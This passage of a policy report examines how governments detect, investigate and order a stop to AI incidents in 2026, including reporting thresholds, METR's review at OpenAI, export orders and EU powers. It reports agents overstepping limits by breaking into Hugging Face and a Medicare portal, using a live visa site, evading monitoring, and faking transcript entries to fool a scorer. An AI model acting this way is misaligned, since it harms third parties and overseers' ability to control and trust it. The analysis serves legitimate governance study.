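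If harm doubles every 12 hours, as in the earlier example, it grows fourfold in 24 hours, 64-fold in 72 hours and 1,024-fold in the five days that the EU's code allows for a cybersecurity breach. California's 15 days allow 30 doublings, by which time almost any outbreak would have run out of targets. The 24-hour exception applies only if there is a risk of death or serious injury. The developer of a program that was spreading through company networks and destroying data could have the full 15 days to report it, or no duty to report it at all.

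### Incidents below the threshold

According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. "Catastrophic" harm means, roughly, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so most of the four categories did not apply.

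The remaining kind covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no harm results. Someone could argue that this includes agents that set up an unauthorised message board and read the credentials for a monitoring tool. But the behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside a test designed to elicit it. Both conditions are open to interpretation, and the developer's lawyers interpret them first. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in these state laws.

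The EU's threshold has similar problems. The intrusion caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure and arguably did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office anyway, and the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient. The duty to report may have had some effect even though it was unclear whether it applied. But a regulator will find it harder to demand a better report if the company can reply that it did not have to file one.

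The AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release narrows the duty further. The July intrusion centred on an internal research model, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Developers give some of their most capable systems the fewest restrictions before release, because they want to find out what the systems can do. The exemption suits laboratory experiments better than tests of systems connected to the internet. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so the exemption would be less likely to cover the Philadelphia tip, but a single false tip that went to a spam folder is not a serious incident under the Act.

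None of these AI laws clearly requires reports of near misses. The warnings inside OpenAI on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July would all have gone unreported, including the security incident that gave a government its best opportunity to intervene. NIS2 is somewhat broader, since it counts incidents capable of causing severe disruption and lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. The voluntary US guidance from October goes further by providing channels for reporting near misses and counting an event as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

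Hoefer gives an example of an incident this wider definition would cover. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. A law that covers only injury or damage would not have required a report. But a report would help governments learn that an agent had left its test and used a live government service, before a model does the same with a more important form.

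Legislators had some reason to write narrow thresholds. It is easy to agree on whether someone has died, but "could have caused harm" describes many events at a company that tests hacking agents. Legislators also had no standard definition of an incident to copy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses.

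Australia will soon have to choose which AI incidents companies must report. Its prime minister announced on 10 November that AI companies would face mandatory safeguards, including a requirement to report security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and the government plans to legislate in 2027. PM&C's review had recommended considering "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents by agents. If Australia instead copied California's definition, its law would not cover the Medicare breach.

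### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's brief appeared on 18 September, the day Google confirmed the Gemini intrusions. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing agents.
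5. Specify what data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would fix most of the threshold problems above. Together they would have covered all the warnings at OpenAI, the Medicare break-in, the Gemini intrusions and the visa forms. Incident reports under California's law already cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so including internal incidents would be a smaller change there than in the EU.

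Better attribution could save even more time, because it does not depend on the developer noticing anything. If the July agents' traffic had carried a reliable sign of its origin, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it found them, instead of waiting a week to learn whose they were. The Philadelphia police could similarly have asked Anthropic about the tip in July, if anyone had checked the spam folder. But an agent that has escaped its limits might remove such a sign, so the sign would probably have to be in the developer's network, out of the agent's reach.

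The recommendations on investigations, evidence and repairs would do little to speed up the first report, but they matter more for the next incident. Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board could serve as a model for the investigations. It reviews significant cyber incidents without assigning fault and makes recommendations to government and industry, according to Tony Burke's ministerial announcement, *Cyber Incident Review Board Established*.

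### Objections to early reporting

Companies often object that early reports are wrong. OpenAI held back its preliminary findings on the Medicare breach until it had completed its investigation, and later admitted that it should have shared them sooner. Companies are understandably cautious, because falsely telling a government that its health system has been hacked causes needless alarm and makes the company look incompetent.

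Staged reporting is meant to solve this. In the early warning under NIS2, an organisation mainly indicates whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected. It gives a first assessment of severity at 72 hours and the likely cause in the final report. OpenAI could have used the same approach in Australia. It had documented the break-in by 12 August, and could have told Services Australia that day which portal was affected and that its own agent had got in. It could have added later that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

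An early report can still do damage if officials treat it as final. A minister might take a hospital system offline because of a mistaken warning. Officials can guard against this by matching their first measure to the quality of the evidence, but an agency that receives no report cannot take even a minor precaution.

A second worry is the volume of reports. Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 test runs found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000. If near misses were a hundred times as common, a review of that size would produce 300 reports, which a small team could read. But OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and at Anthropic's rate, one billion runs would contain about 21,000 break-ins. The real number is surely far lower, because most runs are not hacking tests. Still, no agency could make good use of reports on every odd thing AI agents do at that scale.

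A sensible regime would separate urgent reports from the rest. A developer could report immediately when an agent enters somebody else's system or gets past a control meant to contain it, and report less serious near misses in a monthly summary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. In American aviation, airlines must report accidents, while pilots and others voluntarily send about 100,000 reports a year to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not punish pilots, runs that system and reads the reports.

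The 2026 cases suggest that bad reporting channels can be as much of a problem as a high volume of reports. OpenAI's single email sat unread for a day and a half because the company had sent it to an inbox for the general public. A staffed telephone line would have avoided this delay if OpenAI had used it. The law can also set a deadline for the recipient, as NIS2 does by requiring the national authority to reply to an early warning within 24 hours where possible. By comparison, Services Australia took twelve days to contact OpenAI.

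The objection about lawsuits is harder to answer. Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. An AI safety group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, ABC News notes, and Alabama has issued its subpoena. Criminal liability seems more remote. The main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, and Fischer and Presta argue that no clearly responsible party can be identified when an AI system acts by itself. But a general counsel will also worry about civil claims, and will tend to advise the company to disclose less and to do so later. California's penalty for failing to report, at most $1 million per violation, does little to outweigh that advice for a company worth hundreds of billions.

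The usual way to encourage companies to report is a safe harbour, a rule that limits how others can use a report against the company that made it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one for AI developers, to overcome their reluctance to disclose information that could increase their legal exposure. It also suggested a kind of bond for a voluntary scheme, in which developers would pay a sum up front and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith.

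Safe harbours already exist in cyber law. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* describes a "limited use" obligation, which restricts how officials can share what a business tells the National Cyber Security Coordinator after an incident. Under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability. CIRCIA bars courts from admitting a report as evidence, but plaintiffs can still obtain the company's ordinary records.

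These rules mostly protect victims of hacking, such as a hospital that has lost its data, whereas an AI developer may be reporting a hack by its own agent. If a safe harbour excused the break-in, the developer would have less reason to prevent the next one, and the victim could lose a fair claim for compensation. Protecting only the report, as CIRCIA does, avoids most of these problems but reassures the company less, because plaintiffs can often prove the same facts from other documents. Nobody yet knows how much earlier AI companies would report under such a rule, so there is good reason to pilot it first, as GovAI suggests.

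A safe harbour can also have a deadline. The US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally, but only if the pilot reports it within ten days, and the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar limit for AI developers would give a company's lawyers a reason to recommend reporting quickly. Anthropic would just have met a ten-day limit, since it told the Philadelphia police after nine days, but OpenAI would have missed it because it took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia.

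## Establishing what happened: evidence and expertise

Even a prompt report may describe only a symptom, such as a failed server or a set of copied files. Before officials can choose a measure, they need to know several things:

- whether an AI system is involved
- whose system it is
- whether it is still active
- whether a person directed it
- how far it has spread

The answers determine whom the officials should call. A developer can switch off its own escaped model, but if a criminal is running a copy on rented machines, it is more important to call the police and the machines' owner.

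### Why the basic facts take time

An AI incident can look like an ordinary fault at first. When an internal service at OpenAI failed on 4 July 2026, staff did not find signs of an intrusion until the next day. A government duty officer who heard about the failure on the first day would have had no reason to call an AI specialist. Hacking by an AI agent also leaves much the same traces in a log as hacking by a person. CNAS warns that it may often be unclear whether a cyber or biological incident involves AI, and that officials could therefore miss early warnings.

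Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. Investigators often begin with the network address an attack came from, which can lead them to the wrong organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review carried out with Redwood Research at OpenAI, reports that the July agents reached the internet partly through a computing environment rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. The agents had access to it because that customer had been hacked. Investigators who traced the agents' traffic could have ended up questioning a company that was itself a victim.

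A victim also can't easily tell whether the system is still active. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, they kept running at OpenAI for another six days. Lulls can be misleading too. Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know. An official watching the traffic might have concluded that the attack was over, but the agents stole from Hugging Face again the next day.

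To find out whether a person directed an agent, investigators need the agent's instructions, which usually only the developer or user has. From outside, the July attack could have looked like the work of an organised criminal group, since about 700 agents took part and some assigned tasks to others. But OpenAI had instructed each agent to attack a test program through one specified flaw, and nothing in the task called for an attack on Hugging Face. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions, so the original prompt may explain only part of what they did.

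The extent of an incident often becomes clear last, because each victim sees only its own machines. Counting all the victims requires either a report from each one or a reliable record from the agents. METR's review did not cover whether the agents had used their message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The board contained more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. At 30 seconds per message, one person would need about 13 working weeks to read the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files. The transcripts were much longer, and many contained millions of tokens (words or parts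 of words).

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. METR says the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without them, but also that they were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and the analysis did not make clear that it was malicious.

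GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the attackers, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not catch the model lying about the attack but is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. An agency in a hurry would face the same problem if it used a suspect developer's model to investigate that developer.

Some of the records were false. The July agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had solved their tasks, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such entries. All the ones METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than a human investigator, but METR may have missed subtler ones. Resets of the agents' computing environments had also erased some activity, and the transcripts gave no times for individual actions,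 so the investigators had to reconstruct the times.

Their understanding changed a good deal between visits. During the first two, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Only on the third did they receive a much fuller set of 1,196 and learn that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the message board, was the name of an agent that was one of the main organisers. They had previously thought it was a stage of some large project. A minister briefed after four days of expert work on site might have heard about the phases of an operation but nothing about its most active coordinator.

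Containment had also made some evidence unavailable. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators could not query it or reproduce its behaviour. That was a sensible precaution, but a government that orders a shutdown should decide at the same time whether investigators may later run an isolated copy.

In July, the safety filters of commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's own analysis of the attack. Developers build these filters to stop people from using models for hacking, but a defender who pastes in an intruder's code can look like an intruder. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines. METR also had trouble with OpenAI's filters until OpenAI gave it access without them, which METR calls "crucial" to the work. An agency can't rely on getting such an exemption during a crisis. It could arrange one with each developer in advance,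 or keep a capable open-weight model on its own hardware, which would also avoid sending a victim's stolen passwords to another company.

### The terms of access

OpenAI invited the investigators. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set the period to be covered as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data, and they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR accepted computing credits but no payment. It was free to describe the terms, and its report opens with a statement that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

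These terms excluded much of what a regulator would want to know. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security compromise, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's complaint about relying on OpenAI's own account also applies in part to the review, because OpenAI chose the period and supplied the records. METR also discloses that it relies on good working relationships with AI companies and worried that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It says this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

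In OpenAI's favour, it twice invited the investigators back after they pointed out gaps in the data, and it let them read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Investigators with legal powers might have received less help, since a company that fears a penalty will route every request through its lawyers. But the voluntary approach fails when a company has something worse to hide and invites nobody, which is the case for GovAI's proposal to require independent investigations of serious incidents.

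CNAS proposed an AI Security Review Board for this purpose in November 2025. The board would have full-time members and the power to subpoena companies, and companies that cooperated would receive liability protections. Its model is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated how Chinese state-backed hackers read US government email through Microsoft's cloud in May 2023. Microsoft did not fully understand the breach, and in September 2023 it published a mistaken account of the cause. In its April 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board called the company's security culture "inadequate". But that board had only part-time members and no subpoena power, and it had completed just three major investigations when the Trump administration dismissed all its members in early 2025.

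A board of this kind would help prevent later incidents. But eleven months is far too long to wait during an incident, so a government also needs people who can interpret the evidence within hours.

### Expertise inside government

AI companies employ most of the people who could do this work. CNAS found that the best-paid job in NIST's AI evaluation budget for 2025 paid $164,000 a year, while a role on OpenAI's evaluation team paid between $200,000 and $370,000, plus shares. It also found that some developers cooperated with the US government more than others. One had reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because doing so might expose it to liability or regulation.

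CNAS recommended making CAISSI (then called CAISI) the lead agency for AI risks across the federal government, with 100 staff and $59.2 million a year. The staff would include 10 cybersecurity experts, 10 biologists and 20 general evaluation scientists. CNAS also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan to compel companies to share information if voluntary sharing broke down. The proposed budget includes $5 million for computing. The METR and Redwood team used about 8% of that amount in six days, so a dozen investigations of similar size would leave almost nothing for CAISSI's ordinary testing.

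CAISSI is still much smaller than that, and its allocation remains $10 million a year. The centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

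NIST (2026) presented a budget request for the 2027 fiscal year that would raise the centre's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million if Congress approves it. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even $28 million would be less than half of what CNAS recommended and about a third of the UK AI Security Institute's $88 million.

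The EU's AI Office started with $54.2 million and had more than 100 experts by late 2025, by CNAS's count. But its 36-person enforcement unit would have to assess any new incident while also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

In October the US administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hope that the move will bring it more prominence and money. During an incident, the move could get findings to decision-makers sooner, but a foreign government or a court might give them less weight if it suspected political editing.

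Access may be a tighter constraint than headcount, at least for a single incident. METR and Redwood sent three people, which any of these agencies could probably spare. The agencies would find it harder to get the transcripts, a large supply of computing power and a developer's researchers to explain the data, all of which OpenAI provided voluntarily. An incident with dozens of victims would require more people, because somebody would have to read each victim's logs.

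### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has rehearsed a crisis in which officials must choose a response before they know who caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times over two months from spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

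The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was behind it. The participants had to advise the president on how to respond, including whether to take military action against a suspected state and whether to shut down digital systems to stop the attack from spreading.

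Their advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread further. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation, so a wrong guess could waste time and also alienate the country whose help mattered most.

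Uncertainty made the participants cautious in some ways, but not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards aggressive and disruptive preventive measures. They lacked the information to target these measures well. In all four runs they doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and they did not know which ones to shut down first. With nothing better available, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also asked how much harm the shutdowns themselves would do.

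The second half was set a week later. The participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. The participants no longer had to decide whether to retaliate against a state, but they still did not know how to stop the agents. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many thought that by then an effective response might be nearly impossible.

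The exercise provides limited evidence about a real crisis. There were only four runs, and RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options between them. The organisers invited people partly for their interest in AI, so a real committee might take longer to consider a rogue agent. RAND also wrote both halves in advance, so the exercise didn't test whether the first round of advice would have worked. Most importantly for speed, the answer about the source arrived after a week because RAND had scripted it that way. The exercise therefore can't show how long attribution would really take, or whether it would be right.

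The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people find they lack. Participants asked for faster ways to analyse AI systems and trace attacks, sturdier infrastructure, and a response plan written before the crisis. These requests are fairly predictable from a group that had just struggled without such things, but the options against China were incompatible regardless of who took part.

### Acting before the source is known

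Some measures, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses, make sense whatever the source. Their participants named strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. "No-regret" is somewhat optimistic for isolating data centres, because isolating one that has not been compromised could cut off a hospital or a payment system.

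A rough calculation can help with such cases. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a data centre is the source of an attack, and they expect to know for certain in three days. Isolating it for those three days would cost its customers $5 million. If it is the source, isolation would also prevent $40 million of damage. The expected benefit is 0.3 × $40 million, or $12 million, so isolating it is worthwhile. In general, with p for the probability that the suspicion is correct, B for the damage prevented if it is and C for the cost of the measure, acting now is better than waiting when

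p × B > C

In this example, officials should act if they are more than 12.5% sure. They would need to be much surer before a military strike, which could start a war with the wrong country. The probabilities in a real crisis would be guesses, but the formula still shows why officials should not demand the same standard of proof for every measure.

| Measure | What officials must know first | Harm if they are mistaken |
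|---|---|---|
| Ask companies to preserve records | That an incident may have happened | Very little |
| Warn possible victims what to look for | Some technical signs of the intrusion | Wasted staff time |
| Replace passwords and close the flaw | How the intruder got in | Brief disruption |
| Isolate a data centre | Where the harmful activity is running | Lost services for its customers |
| Shut down a developer's model | Whose model it is | Lost services and research |
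| Retaliate against a state | Who directed the attack | Possibly war |

The first four measures do not require attribution. To shut down a model, officials must identify its developer, but they do not need to know whether a person directed the agent, which often takes longer to establish. If they answer every question before acting, they delay the milder measures to gather evidence that only the drastic ones require.

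Officials also have to judge how serious an incident is, and a shared scale might save some argument. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes one, based on the way intelligence agencies track threats. It lists seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal
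- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

Warning levels then run from 0, normal operation, to 5, at which the means of control have failed and corrective measures no longer work.

The July intrusion shows how hard it would be to apply the scale quickly. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and the agents were taking a test. But they also gained unauthorised access, coordinated in ways that circumvented human control, tampered with records and harmed another company, which fits much of the description of level 4. An official could have defended either rating on 21 July. The tampering would have been one of the best reasons to choose level 4, but it became public only with METR's report on 26 August.

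Hugging Face could end the intrusion on its own systems without a severity rating or knowing who was responsible, but to stop the agents everywhere else, someone had to find out where they were running.

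## The legal power to order a stop

OpenAI shut down its models in July 2026 without being ordered to. Another developer might refuse to shut down, because it thinks officials exaggerate the danger or because a shutdown would cut off millions of customers. Officials would then need a law that lets them force it to stop, and the procedure in that law would largely determine how long the decision takes.

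The United States has forced one such stop, using an export law, and took about a day to do it. The EU has a law written for AI models but has not yet used it to restrict one. British ministers might have to fall back on a statute that Parliament passed after floods and fuel protests.

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government evaluate their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that nothing in it authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

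The warning came from Amazon, whose security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and a 24-hour scramble followed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, which comes from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic refused.

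At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary. The letter required the company to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

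On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

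No other government measure in the 2026 cases took effect so quickly, partly because the letter named two commercial products and Anthropic only had to close access to them. OpenAI's ten-day shutdown in July was harder because staff had to find related versions of a model inside the company.

The other reason is a legal tool called an "is informed" letter. Commerce can use one to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, with no published draft or comment period. Export law also exempts such decisions from most of the ordinary rules on court review. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the former government lawyer Brian Egan finds nothing new in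 the tool itself but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

### An export law without an obvious export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. The first lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second covers exports that might end up with military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. The order applied to every foreign person in the world, including a nurse in Canada, and it is hard to justify that scope on the second ground.

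A more basic problem is whether using a hosted model involves an export at all. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

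Commerce can argue that access to a model can leak some of the underlying technology, because foreign laboratories can ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the rules don't treat sharing the runnable version of ordinary software with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is slightly more sympathetic to the government. Some of the models' answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology, but this would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not catch them.

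None of these doubts delayed the order. Anthropic disagreed with it but complied the same evening. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The target of a short order may have to obey it for its full duration before a court can rule on whether it was lawful.

The same power would probably have been useless against the July agents. They were running inside OpenAI, and the main model was not on sale. An export order could have barred foreigners from using that model, but OpenAI could have complied fully while the agents kept running. Commerce could quickly withdraw a product, but that power did not extend to stopping a dangerous activity inside a laboratory.

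### Licensing by request

The June order also changed what the government could get by asking. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that these steps add up to licensing. Developers formally volunteer, but they have all seen what happened to Anthropic. The argument has support beyond the administration's opponents on the left. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the scheme as involuntary preapproval in June. Conner can't show that OpenAI would have refused the request if Anthropic's models had stayed online,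 and a company might well agree to a short delay for its own reasons. Still, it is difficult to decline a request from officials who have just switched off a competitor's product.

The government finished the framework for its voluntary scheme in early August but did not publish it. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, noted that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether a participating developer may still share a model with other governments.

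An informal request is the quickest measure available to a government because it needs no statute or paperwork. It works on a large American company with a lot to lose, but it would do much less against a developer that is prepared to fight or is based abroad, and nothing against a model whose weights are already public. The request also leaves no written decision for a customer to challenge.

### Two bills, two thresholds

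Members of Congress have at least two proposals for a dedicated power to order a stop. The first is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House and which has attracted little interest so far. Its text is timestamped 13 July, more than a week before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the sponsors had a bill ready when the news came.

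The bill would require the largest developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model, and a company that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Officials could issue an order without a court's approval, but the company could get an expedited review afterwards, according to Enterprise DNA, a consultancy. Requiring companies to have this ability may matter as much as the power to order a shutdown, because a company that has prepared for one should manage it faster than OpenAI did.

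The power to order a shutdown applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The July agents met neither condition, because OpenAI had not deployed the main model and the harm was modest.

The second proposal was a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws and let outside evaluators work without a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws, which it described as "not precise enough" (The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

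Going to court first need not take long, because American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before the other side has appeared. Proving the government's case would be harder. Harm that keeps doubling looks small at first, so a judge who asked early on for evidence of imminent catastrophe might see very little. The draft would almost certainly have prevented the June order, which rested on one disputed technique for getting round safeguards. The draft also would not have helped anyone stop OpenAI's tests between 5 and 7 July, because nobody could have shown that a catastrophe was coming.

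States have less power to order a halt. California's SB 53 requires reports and lets the state seek penalties, but it doesn't authorize anyone to switch off a model. State attorneys general can demand records and can ask a court for an injunction if they think a company is breaking consumer-protection law. California's attorney general announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in early September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*), 11 weeks after the intrusion ended.

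### The EU's four steps

In the EU, the power to stop a general-purpose model belongs to the European Commission, acting through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use four measures under the AI Act:

1. Request information. The AI Office asks a developer for documents and sets a deadline for the reply.
2. Evaluate. If the documents are not enough, or if the model may pose a risk across the EU, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model for this purpose.
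3. Restrict. The Commission can ask the developer to fix a breach, reduce a risk, limit the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
4. Fine. A developer that breaks the rules, gives wrong information or ignores a request for measures can pay up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

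These measures usually come in this order, but the wording of the Act does not seem to require an evaluation before the Commission asks for a recall. In an emergency the Commission could, in principle, go straight to the third step, though the company would probably argue that it had to investigate first. The articles on these powers contain no emergency procedure and set the Commission no deadline, so nobody knows how quickly a recall could happen.

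A recall would share the main weakness of the American export order. It removes a model from the European market, so it wouldn't apply to an unreleased model running on servers in California.

### When the EU "opened" its investigation

Sources disagree about whether the Commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office "opened an investigation" after it found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, and the Italian site Punto Informatico ran a similar headline in October, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. But in December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations were still to come. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

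Both can be right, because "investigation" can mean any official inquiry or a formal proceeding against a company. The steps were as follows:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| By 21 July | OpenAI tells the Commission about the intrusion | Report from the company |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | No step against either company |
| By mid-October | OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents, which the AI Office finds insufficient | Voluntary cooperation |
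| 9 October | Commissioner Henna Virkkunen announces that the first information requests have gone to leading developers | Step 1 |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are among the recipients | Step 1 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January | Still step 1 |

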